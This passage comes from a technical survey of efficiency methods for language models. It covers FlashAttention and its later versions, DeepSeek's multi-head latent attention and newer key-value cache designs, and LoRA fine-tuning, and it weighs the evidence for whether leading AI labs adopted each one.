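| NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| With FlashAttention | 2.7 | 6.9 |

The threefold speedup in the paper's abstract is relative to Hugging Face's widely used code. The speedup over Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA had already optimised for training, was about 1.7-fold and is a better guide to what a large developer would have gained. All three implementations produced equally good models, to within 0.1 in perplexity.

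The savings also let developers train models on longer inputs. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained with a context of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took with a context of 1,024. The longer context improved the model's perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5. On Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a line connects two points, earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing. A transformer with FlashAttention read all 16,384 pixels and was right 61.4 per cent of the time. However, some approximate methods were faster than FlashAttention on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

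### What NVIDIA and Google already had

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) worked out the running maximum and sum at NVIDIA, in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, four years before Dao and colleagues used them in FlashAttention. A safe softmax normally goes through its input three times, to find the maximum, add up the exponentials and compute the results. Their version combined the first two passes, which cut the memory accesses per number from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times faster on a V100.

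They also suggested merging softmax with the layer before it. Softmax was still limited by memory access, and merging the two would avoid a round trip to memory, though they warned that this would be "more challenging". They were thinking mainly of the softmax at the end of a model, which is used to choose the next word. In attention, softmax comes between two matrix multiplications, and FlashAttention merges all three operations.

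Google researchers came closer in December 2021 with *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021). The paper presented an exact method that split the queries, keys and values into chunks, kept track of the maximum attention score and recomputed the chunks in the backward pass. On 16,384 tokens, the method reduced the extra memory for a forward pass from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes, and a single chip could process a million tokens. Rabe and Staats wrote that the trick had apparently been "simply overlooked by the community". They later learned that another group had published part of it in 2019 without discussing how much memory it could save.

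At 16,384 tokens, the method in "Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory" was about 13 per cent slower than standard attention in the forward pass, and about 35 per cent slower when it also computed gradients. However, it trained one small transformer about 4 per cent faster.

Rabe and Staats, at Google, set out to minimise peak memory use, whereas Dao and colleagues set out to minimise how often data moved. The Google method keeps a separate partial result for every chunk of keys and values and combines them at the end, while FlashAttention updates a single output as it goes. FlashAttention also runs as one kernel and has its own hand-derived backward pass.

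Rabe and Staats ran their tests on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In a later revision of their paper, they explained that standard attention already made balanced use of a TPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth, which was one reason they had not seen the speedups that Dao's team got on GPUs. Google's researchers therefore had less to gain from counting memory accesses.

Google had already published an equivalent way to save memory. There is no sign that it also had the fast version. Another team at Google could have written a fast version for GPUs without publishing it, but that is speculation.

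NVIDIA, a chipmaker and not a leading developer of language models, may have been even closer to FlashAttention. It had online softmax, and its engineer Young-Jun Ko had written a kernel that merged the steps of attention. Dao's team started from that kernel's public code, which Ko explained to them. But the NVIDIA program that set the BERT record was slower than FlashAttention, so the company had probably not yet combined these techniques as FlashAttention did.

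Most of the techniques in FlashAttention were public by the end of 2021, and Dao and colleagues described computing in blocks and recomputing intermediate values as established methods. Their contributions were to design exact attention around memory traffic, analyze how much traffic this saves, and write a working kernel for both training passes. The kernel was probably the most valuable of these to other developers. In their limitations section, they noted that every new variant of attention would need its own kernel, which would take considerable effort to write in a low-level language, and that a kernel for one generation of chips might not work on the next.

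### Three more versions

The first version used only 25 to 40 per cent of the A100's theoretical speed. Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) made the kernel 1.7 to 3 times as fast on the same chip, partly by doing less rescaling. Dao explained why this helps in the announcement by Together AI (2023), a cloud company he was joining as chief scientist. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplications but only 19.5 trillion in other 32-bit arithmetic, so each rescaling operation takes as long as 16 operations inside a matrix multiplication.

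FlashAttention-2 also divides work more evenly among a GPU's processing units. The first version assigned each attention head of each text to one unit, so a single long text with 16 heads would leave 92 units idle on a GPU with 108. Version 2 also splits the text itself across units. It trained GPT-style models up to 1.3 times faster than the first version did, and up to 2.8 times faster than training without FlashAttention.

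Companies had a larger part in the next version, FlashAttention-3 (2024). NVIDIA's *Next Generation of FlashAttention* describes it as a collaboration with Meta, Princeton University, Together AI and Colfax, a company whose research group specialises in GPU software. It is designed for NVIDIA's H100, which can load data and multiply matrices while other parts of the chip compute softmax. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2. It could also use 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise, with 2.6 times less error than a standard 8-bit method. The team credited NVIDIA's engineers with one of the 8-bit techniques, so by this stage companies were contributing ideas as well as adopting them.

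The B200, a chip from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processing units computes exponentials no faster. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated that for a block of 256 queries and 128 keys, the exponentials and the matrix multiplications each take 2,048 clock cycles. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is traffic to and from SRAM.

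Version 4 computes 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials with a cubic polynomial, on circuits that would otherwise be mostly idle. The approximation is accurate enough because rounding the results to 16 bits causes an error about 40 times larger. The kernel also skips most of the rescaling by keeping the old maximum unless a new one would shrink the old sums by more than a factor of 256. In the worked example, it would keep 2 as the reference after the second block. The sums would then be 8.89 and 244.4, and their ratio would still be 27.5.

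With these changes, the kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, 71 per cent of the theoretical limit. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. Zadouri and colleagues worked with NVIDIA to put some of their techniques into cuDNN, and they report that newer versions of the library perform about as well as the kernel.

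Another kernel, by two Meta engineers and a Colfax researcher, suggests that little speed is left to gain on this chip. For attention without a mask, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, subtracted a fixed number instead of the running maximum. For masked attention, they subtracted the largest score in the first block and recomputed the result if numerical checks failed. Their kernel was 7.3 per cent faster than version 4 on average across 24 test cases, but 1.5 per cent slower in the masked forward pass, which language models use. In one unmasked test, the matrix units were already busy for all but 77 of every 2,125 cycles.

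The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention's speedups depend on particular chips. Version 3 does not run on the B200, and its 8-bit mode does not work on the A100. Even a developer that fully understood the 2022 paper would have had to write new kernels for each generation of hardware or use the ones that Dao and the companies involved in the project kept publishing.

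### Adoption through shared software

Developers can use FlashAttention without deciding to. By July 2023, Driss Guessous had built it into PyTorch, the software framework that began at Meta and that many developers use to write and train models. In its announcement, Together AI also thanks Daniel Haziza for a version in the xFormers library. In 2026, PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* announced that its tool for custom forms of attention could run on version 4, which made it 1.2 to 3.2 times faster in demanding cases. NVIDIA confirms that its cuDNN library includes techniques from version 4, and that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running finished models, are compatible with it. *Open-Source Attention Optimizations*, a 2025 talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, traced this family of software back to NVIDIA's early merged kernel and FlashAttention.

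*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) contains one of the clearest statements about FlashAttention's role in training, although it comes from outside the leading companies. The paper describes Falcon, a family of open-weight models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and reports that FlashAttention was the main reason for the developers' improved training speed. It saved so much memory that they could stop discarding and recomputing other intermediate results.

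The best evidence that a leading developer adopted FlashAttention is still OpenAI's gpt-oss model card. There is also earlier evidence in public code. In its announcement, Together AI thanks Phil Tillet for writing a version of FlashAttention in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. Tillet created Triton and developed it at OpenAI, so at least one person there knew the algorithm in detail by mid-2023. Neither document shows what OpenAI used to train its main models.

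Meta is deeply involved with FlashAttention, but mostly with tools. Two Meta employees co-wrote the version 4 paper, and Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided some of the computing power. PyTorch's developers checked the new version by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 1,000 steps on 64 H100s. This was a software test and is not evidence of how Meta trained the Llama models it released.

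The papers and announcements about FlashAttention contain no first-hand evidence that Anthropic or Google used it. Together AI's post mentions Claude and GPT-4, but only as examples of models with long contexts. Google's use is harder to infer because it has TPUs, which need their own kernels. After 2023, any company training on NVIDIA chips with standard software would have had to make a deliberate effort to avoid FlashAttention's methods, so Anthropic may well have used them. This is an inference from how the software spread, and it is weaker than any documentary evidence.

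A Stanford-led team published FlashAttention. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card is the firmest evidence that a leading developer adopted it, though another company may have reported using it earlier. This is evidence of the second grade, as it is for OpenAI's use of rotary embeddings. Google had published the memory-saving half of the idea five months before the FlashAttention paper, but its version lacked the speed that made other developers want FlashAttention.

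## Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the key-value cache by storing a compressed form of each token's keys and values. FlashAttention speeds up the attention calculation but doesn't shrink this cache. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced MLA in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2 and used it again that December in DeepSeek-V3.

In long conversations, reading the cache can take far longer than the arithmetic done with it. Each second, NVIDIA's H100 can load 3.35 trillion bytes from its main memory and perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations, or almost 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte (McCormick, 2025, *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*). Standard attention does only about one operation per byte of cache, so the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time. Processing many conversations together doesn't help,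 because each has its own cache.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Google researchers had already published two remedies. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, proposed multi-query attention, in which every head has its own query but all heads share one key and one value per token. For $T$ tokens and $H$ heads of length $d_h$, *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the number of cached values per layer as

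$$\text{standard: }2THd_h\qquad\text{multi-query: }2Td_h$$

With 64 heads, the cache is 64 times smaller. Generation gets faster, but the model gets somewhat worse and training can become less stable. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes the loss of quality to the parameters that sharing removes.

Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues published in May 2023, splits the heads into $G$ groups. Each group shares a key and a value, so the cache holds $2TGd_h$ numbers. Setting $G$ to 1 gives multi-query attention, and setting it to $H$ gives standard attention. With a moderate number of groups, Ainslie's team got close to the quality of standard attention and the speed of multi-query attention. OpenAI used grouped-query attention with eight groups in gpt-oss.

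### Caching one short vector

DeepSeek's method gives every head its own keys and values but doesn't store them. In each layer, a learned matrix compresses the token's representation $h$ into a short vector $c$, known as the latent. Two more matrices for each head $i$ can rebuild that head's key and value from it:

$$c=W^{D}h,\qquad k_i=W_i^{K}c,\qquad v_i=W_i^{V}c$$

In DeepSeek-V3, $h$ has 7,168 numbers and $c$ has 512. Each layer has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so standard attention would cache 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA caches the 512 numbers of the latent $c$ and another 64 that encode position, for a total of 576, about 57 times fewer.

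The keys of all 128 heads contain 16,384 numbers in total, but the model computes them all from the same 512, so they can't vary independently. The method works only if the heads' keys and values overlap enough for a short vector to hold the information the model needs. Training adjusts the compression matrix along with the rest of the model, so it can learn which information to keep. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes MLA from methods that compress the cache of an already trained model.

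DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, or 9.2 gigabytes for a text of 131,072 tokens. Standard attention with the same heads would need 524 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte processors could hold.

Other methods can have a smaller cache than MLA. With heads of this size, multi-query attention would store 256 numbers per token and layer, and grouped-query attention with two groups would store 512. The case for MLA is that it loses less quality than those methods at a similar cache size.

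DeepSeek also compresses the queries, to 1,536 numbers in V3. This saves memory during training but doesn't affect the cache, which contains no queries.

### Folding the matrices together

A smaller cache would be of little use if the program had to rebuild every head's keys and values for the whole text at each step. It can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication:

$$q_i^{\top}k_i=q_i^{\top}\left(W_i^{K}c\right)=\left((W_i^{K})^{\top}q_i\right)^{\top}c$$

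The program multiplies the new token's query by the transposed matrix once, then compares the result with every cached latent, without computing the keys.

Suppose the latent is (2, 1), the query is (1, 2) and the rebuilding matrix is

$$W^{K}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rebuilt key is (2, 3), so the score is 2 + 6 = 8. The other route turns the query into (3, 2), and its dot product with the latent is 6 + 2 = 8. If another token has the latent (0, 1), the program can reuse (3, 2) and compute that token's score, 2, with one more dot product.

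Values work in a similar way. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, then

$$\sum_j a_jW_i^{V}c_j=W_i^{V}\sum_j a_jc_j$$

so the program can average the latents first and apply the matrix once. Because all these matrices are fixed after training, developers can also multiply them in advance, folding the key matrix into the one that produces the queries and the value matrix into the one that combines the heads' outputs.

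Each head in multi-head latent attention compares vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, and McCormick estimates that the method takes about four times as many operations as standard attention. But all 128 heads use the same latent, so the processor can load it once and use it 128 times. Counting both the scores and the averages, V3's attention does about 240 operations for each byte of cache if the kernel loads each latent only once. That is close to the H100's limit of almost 300 operations per byte. Grouped-query attention with 128 heads in eight groups does 16 per byte.

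MLA therefore uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be mostly idle. The extra arithmetic is a disadvantage when memory isn't the limit, and McCormick warns that MLA can be slower than standard attention on short texts.

### A separate key for position

Rotary embeddings interfere with this folding. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score for a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ becomes

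$$(R_mq_i)^{\top}(R_nW_i^{K}c)=q_i^{\top}R_{n-m}W_i^{K}c$$

The rotation now comes between the query and the rebuilding matrix, and it differs for each distance $n-m$. To generate a token after 100,000 others, the program would need 100,000 folded versions of each head's query instead of one. Rebuilding and rotating all the keys instead would also give up most of the saving.

DeepSeek's solution, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out in full, is to handle position separately. Each head gets a second query of 64 numbers, and each token gets a second key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. Rotation applies only to these. With $C$ marking the parts that carry content and $R$ the rotated parts, the score is

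$$\frac{q_i^{C}\cdot k_i^{C}+q_i^{R}\cdot k^{R}}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The first product contains no rotation, so folding still works. The second needs only the small shared key, which the program rotates before caching. This key is the extra 64 numbers in the cache. DeepSeek thus went back to Shazeer's idea of one key for all heads, but only for position.

### What DeepSeek measured

The DeepSeek-V2 paper includes ablations, experiments that change one part of a model to measure its effect. Grouped-query attention scored lower than standard attention, as expected. MLA scored slightly higher than standard attention on most tests, despite its much smaller cache.

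Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, found the improvement over standard attention surprising, because compressed keys and values can hold no more information than the originals. They suspect that the improvement came from the separate rotary key and point out that DeepSeek reported no ablation of it. The extra key also makes each head compare 192 numbers instead of 128, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of compression. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims only that MLA's performance is "comparable" to that of standard attention, which would still be a good result for a method that stores so much less.

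Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments behind MLA took 1.56 × 10²³ operations. By the same method, that is about 80 times as many as the experiments in the grouped-query paper took, and about 1,600 times as many as those in the rotary embeddings paper. Other developers deciding whether to use MLA therefore had much better evidence from its inventors than they'd had for rotary embeddings.

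DeepSeek's best-known figures for V2 compare it with DeepSeek 67B, the company's earlier model, rather than with a version of V2 that uses standard attention. V2's cache was 93.3 per cent smaller, and its maximum generation speed across all users was 5.76 times as high. The higher speed is not due to MLA alone, because V2 is also a mixture of experts that uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, while the older model uses all 67 billion.

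The cache figure probably also includes something besides MLA. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a newer model, gives that model's main cache as 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than DeepSeek-V1's. V1, presumably the same 67-billion-parameter model, therefore used about 389,000 bytes per token. V3's latents have the same proportions as V2's, but its cache is only 82 per cent smaller than V1's. Storing each number in 6 bits instead of 16 would account for the difference.

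In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared their company's model with two open-weight models that use grouped-query attention. The table adds figures for gpt-oss-120b, calculated from the dimensions in OpenAI's model card. All figures assume two bytes per number.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516,096 |
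| Qwen 2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 327,680 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Grouped-query | 73,728 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 70,272 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has almost the same cache size as DeepSeek's V3 without using MLA. Developers can therefore build a model with a small cache without MLA, although DeepSeek's comparison makes MLA look indispensable. OpenAI's model has fewer layers than V3 and shorter keys and values, and on long texts its sliding-window layers can cut the cache to about half the size in the table. The two models differ too much to show which method is better. For example, gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth as many parameters as V3.

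### Open-weight models that use MLA

Several other companies have used MLA in open-weight models. Moonshot AI kept DeepSeek's general design for Kimi K2 but made it larger. Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also use MLA. In GLM-5, Z.ai combined MLA with a later DeepSeek technique, sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones.

Sarvam, an Indian company, used grouped-query attention in a model with 30 billion parameters and MLA in one with 105 billion. Its engineers evidently got both methods to work, so they presumably thought MLA was worth the extra complexity only in the larger model. That fits the experience of some practitioners, who find grouped-query attention easier to get right in models below about 100 billion parameters.

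Kimi K3 still has the separate 64-number key but no longer rotates it, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026). DeepSeek added this key only because of rotary embeddings. Moonshot may have found the key useful even without rotation, which would support Wang and Kantarcioglu's suspicion, or may have wanted to keep using software written for the old layout.

Developers can also convert an existing model to MLA. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* describes a procedure that writes out a grouped-query model's shared keys and values as if each head had its own, then factors the matrices that produce them into one shared compression matrix and a rebuilding matrix for each head. The factorization is approximate, so the model needs more training to adapt. In one set of 16-bit tests in *MLAfication* (2026), MLA generated 1.23 to 3.14 times as many tokens per second as grouped-query attention.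 Keeping grouped-query attention and switching to 8-bit numbers gave at most a 1.6-fold gain.

### DeepSeek's replacement for MLA

DeepSeek has since moved on from MLA, which shortens each token's cache entry but still adds one entry per token. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which can process a million tokens, also reduce the number of entries.

They alternate between compressed sparse attention and heavily compressed attention. Compressed sparse attention uses a learned weighted average to merge each block of tokens into one entry, which also draws on the previous block. A small scoring step then selects the entries most relevant to the current token, and attention uses only those. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and uses all the resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, partly because nearby words tend to matter most.

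Each merged entry serves as both the key and the value for every head. DeepSeek has therefore returned to multi-query attention, and its report cites Shazeer's 2019 paper. With no separate keys to rebuild, the model can rotate part of each entry directly. The rotation then also affects the values, so the output for token $i$ would depend on absolute positions. The model corrects this by rotating the output backwards by $i$:

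$$R_{-i}\sum_j a_jR_jc_j=\sum_j a_jR_{j-i}c_j$$

Only the distances $j-i$ remain.

At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10 per cent as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2 per cent of the size needed by a common form of grouped-query attention that uses eight groups and 16-bit numbers. Part of that saving comes from storing most of the numbers in 8 bits.

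*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, shrinks the cache further by having some layers reuse the entries of earlier ones and by storing the main cache in 4-bit numbers. At 890 bytes per token, a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, compared with 70 gigabytes in V3's MLA cache. This doesn't count the recent tokens that each layer stores separately. The model's upper 20 layers also compute their main cache entries from the output of layer 20, so most of a prompt can skip the upper half of the network. DeepSeek adapted this last technique from YOCO, a 2024 design by another group.

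### Praise without documented adoption

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have documented using MLA in any model. The most relevant comment from any of them is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that DeepSeek-V3 contained "particularly innovative improvements" in managing the key-value cache, and that Anthropic had noticed the model when it came out. He didn't name MLA, but it was V3's main method for reducing the cache.

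This praise is not evidence of adoption. Amodei predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, but qualified this with "To the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". He also argued that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs through their own progress rather than by copying.

The remark is more useful as a hint about what Anthropic already knew. Amodei was arguing that DeepSeek's achievements were mostly in line with existing trends, so he would have had little reason to call the cache work innovative if Anthropic had been doing it for years. But the qualification means Anthropic may have been doing so, and someone protecting trade secrets might have written the same sentence. The timing is also puzzling if Anthropic learned of the method from V3, because the V2 paper had been public for eight months.

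OpenAI's released model, gpt-oss, gives firmer evidence, and it points against adoption. The model uses grouped-query attention, even though it came out more than a year after the V2 paper. OpenAI may have chosen differently for its main models, which handle far more traffic. It may also have wanted gpt-oss to run easily on existing software.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names MLA as an example of good research from companies with relatively little computing power. It says richer companies can copy such work, especially when the models are open, but gives no case of one copying MLA. Richer companies could have copied it, since DeepSeek published the equations and the weights. They could equally have studied MLA and decided that shorter attention windows and grouped queries were enough, or gone straight to something like DeepSeek's newer designs.

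DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), but no leading developer is on record as using it, so there is no adoption to grade. Google had already published two other ways to shrink the key-value cache, and OpenAI was using one of them by 2025. No document shows that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had thought of caching a compressed vector before DeepSeek did.

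## Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for adjusting a model after pretraining. It leaves the model's parameters as they are and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021). Their main example of the problem it addresses was the cost of running many customised copies of GPT-3.

### A copy of the model for every customer

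A company may want to fine-tune a model on its own examples, such as past conversations with customers, which can make it much more accurate. With six solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was right 40.6 per cent of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 was right 89.5 per cent of the time.

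Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each customer needs a separate copy of the whole model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a hundred customised copies would fill 35 terabytes. Training a model takes more memory than storing it, because Adam, the usual training procedure, keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter it adjusts. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory.

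Methods already existed for fine-tuning a model without updating all its parameters. In 2019 Neil Houlsby and colleagues, mostly at Google, froze a model's parameters and inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, between the existing ones. Because these layers run in sequence with the rest, they delay the model's output. Hu and colleagues found that two adapter designs added 21 and 30 per cent to GPT-2 medium's processing time when it handled one short text at a time, but only 2 to 3 per cent when it handled 32 longer texts at once. Another method, prefix tuning, trains artificial tokens that go in front of the prompt. These tokens take up some of the model's maximum text length, and Hu's team found them hard to train.

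### Two thin matrices

Let $W$ be one of the model's matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Full fine-tuning adds a change of the same size to it. LoRA freezes $W$ and builds the change from two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update.

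Suppose $r$ is 1, $B$ is the column (1, 2) and $A$ is the row (3, 1). Then

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first. Every row of a rank-1 update is a multiple of a single row, and every row of a rank-8 update is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. This restriction leaves the developer with far fewer numbers to train. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4 per cent of the full matrix.

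Before training, Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. Their product is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before they were added. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the adjustment to each depends on the values in the other.

After training, the developer can add the update to $W$ and store the sum. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, which is LoRA's main advantage over adapters. Alternatively, the developer can keep the thin matrices separate, load the large model once and apply a different pair for each customer. This adds a little computation but lets the processor handle several customers' requests together, which is difficult with merged models.

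### The tests on GPT-3

Hu's team first tested LoRA on smaller models, where it roughly matched full fine-tuning. On the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, LoRA averaged 87.2 across eight language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning. But the team took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications, and LoRA's lead came entirely from one task. On the other seven, full fine-tuning averaged about 0.1 higher.

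The GPT-3 experiments are more relevant to large developers. Applying LoRA at rank 4 to the query and value matrices in all 96 layers gave an update of about 35 megabytes, 10,000 times smaller than the full model. A hundred customised versions would fit in 354 gigabytes, including the shared model. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the program no longer stored gradients or running averages for the frozen parameters. Each V100 processor handled 43.1 tokens per second instead of 32.5, so training on the same text took about a quarter less time.

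The team compared several methods on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and summarising chats (SAMSum). The summarisation score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
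| Bias terms only | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Prefix tuning, every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapters | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

On WikiSQL, scores varied by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well. On MultiNLI, LoRA and adapters both scored about two points higher than full fine-tuning, and even training only the bias terms (constants that the model adds after its matrix multiplications) beat it. The team may not have found good settings for full fine-tuning on that task. The results are strong evidence that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it was better.

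Raising the rank made almost no difference. The WikiSQL score with updates to the query and value matrices was 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64. The choice of matrices mattered more. A rank-8 update to the query matrices alone scored 70.4, while a rank-4 update to both the query and value matrices, with the same number of parameters, scored 73.7.

To find out why such small ranks were enough, Hu and colleagues compared updates trained at rank 8 and rank 64. The updates had little in common beyond their strongest direction, which suggests that much of the rest was noise. In one layer, the original query matrix contained some directions only weakly, and the rank-4 update strengthened them by a factor of about 21. Fine-tuning on these tasks apparently brought out features that GPT-3 had learned in pretraining, which takes less new information than teaching it something unfamiliar. The team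 did not expect such small ranks to work for every task. They wrote that retraining the whole model could well do better if the new task were in a language missing from pretraining.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also left the feed-forward matrices frozen, for simplicity and to train fewer parameters. Many later researchers copied this choice, which turned out to be a poor one.

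### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The GPT-3 tests covered narrow tasks, and two of the datasets were fairly small, with about 56,000 training examples in WikiSQL and about 15,000 in SAMSum. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in conditions closer to pretraining, with very large datasets. It also did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

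In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and colleagues at the start-up Thinking Machines, examined when LoRA's results differ from those of full fine-tuning. The team tested ranks from 1 to 512 on open-weight Llama and Qwen models. For each setting, they tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and compared the best results. In the supervised experiments, they measured loss directly on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning.

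At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along almost the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came earlier at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interprets the slowdown as the update reaching its capacity. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 update to all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so by this estimate it could store about 1.4 billion tokens. That is more than enough for most fine-tuning, but far less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The estimate is rough because a model can learn from examples without memorising them.

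This largely reconciles the study with Biderman's. LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning when there is a lot to learn, but a typical fine-tuning dataset is small enough for LoRA to learn as much.

LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it updates. Updating only the attention matrices did clearly worse than updating only the feed-forward matrices, even when both updates had about 0.25 billion parameters. Updating attention as well as the feed-forward matrices didn't improve results further. Thinking Machines suggests that LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning only if it covers the feed-forward layers, where most of the parameters are. Researchers who followed the 2021 recipe of updating only attention would therefore have gotten worse results than LoRA can produce.

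A badly chosen learning rate could also have skewed comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. Schulman's team could not explain the figure, and its theoretical analysis implied that the factor should depend on the model's width, which it did not. Anyone who used the same rate for both methods would have disadvantaged at least one of them. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar factor, though, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't account for their results.

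LoRA still lost more quality than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not fix this. Both methods worked best with small batches, so the difference may matter little in practice, except to developers who use large batches to spread training over many processors.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, as far as the noisy scores could show. The explanation is that this training gives the model little information to absorb. In supervised training, every token of an example provides information. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Schulman's team used, the model writes a whole answer and gets a single score, worth about one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided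 at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information.

By the same count, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce this training, but the team did not try it. Its own reinforcement learning runs used models with about 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's model is more than 80 times larger.

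LoRA also saves arithmetic. For a matrix of $N$ by $N$, full fine-tuning does three calculations of $N^2$ multiplications per token: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out the change to the matrix. LoRA skips the last of these and adds a little work for its thin matrices, so the totals are

$$\text{full: }3N^2\qquad\text{LoRA: }2N^2+6Nr$$

When $N$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, LoRA needs 33.8 million multiplications, or 67 per cent of the 50.3 million needed without it. The formula leaves out computing the attention scores, which is a larger share of the work on long texts.

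#### Interests and replications

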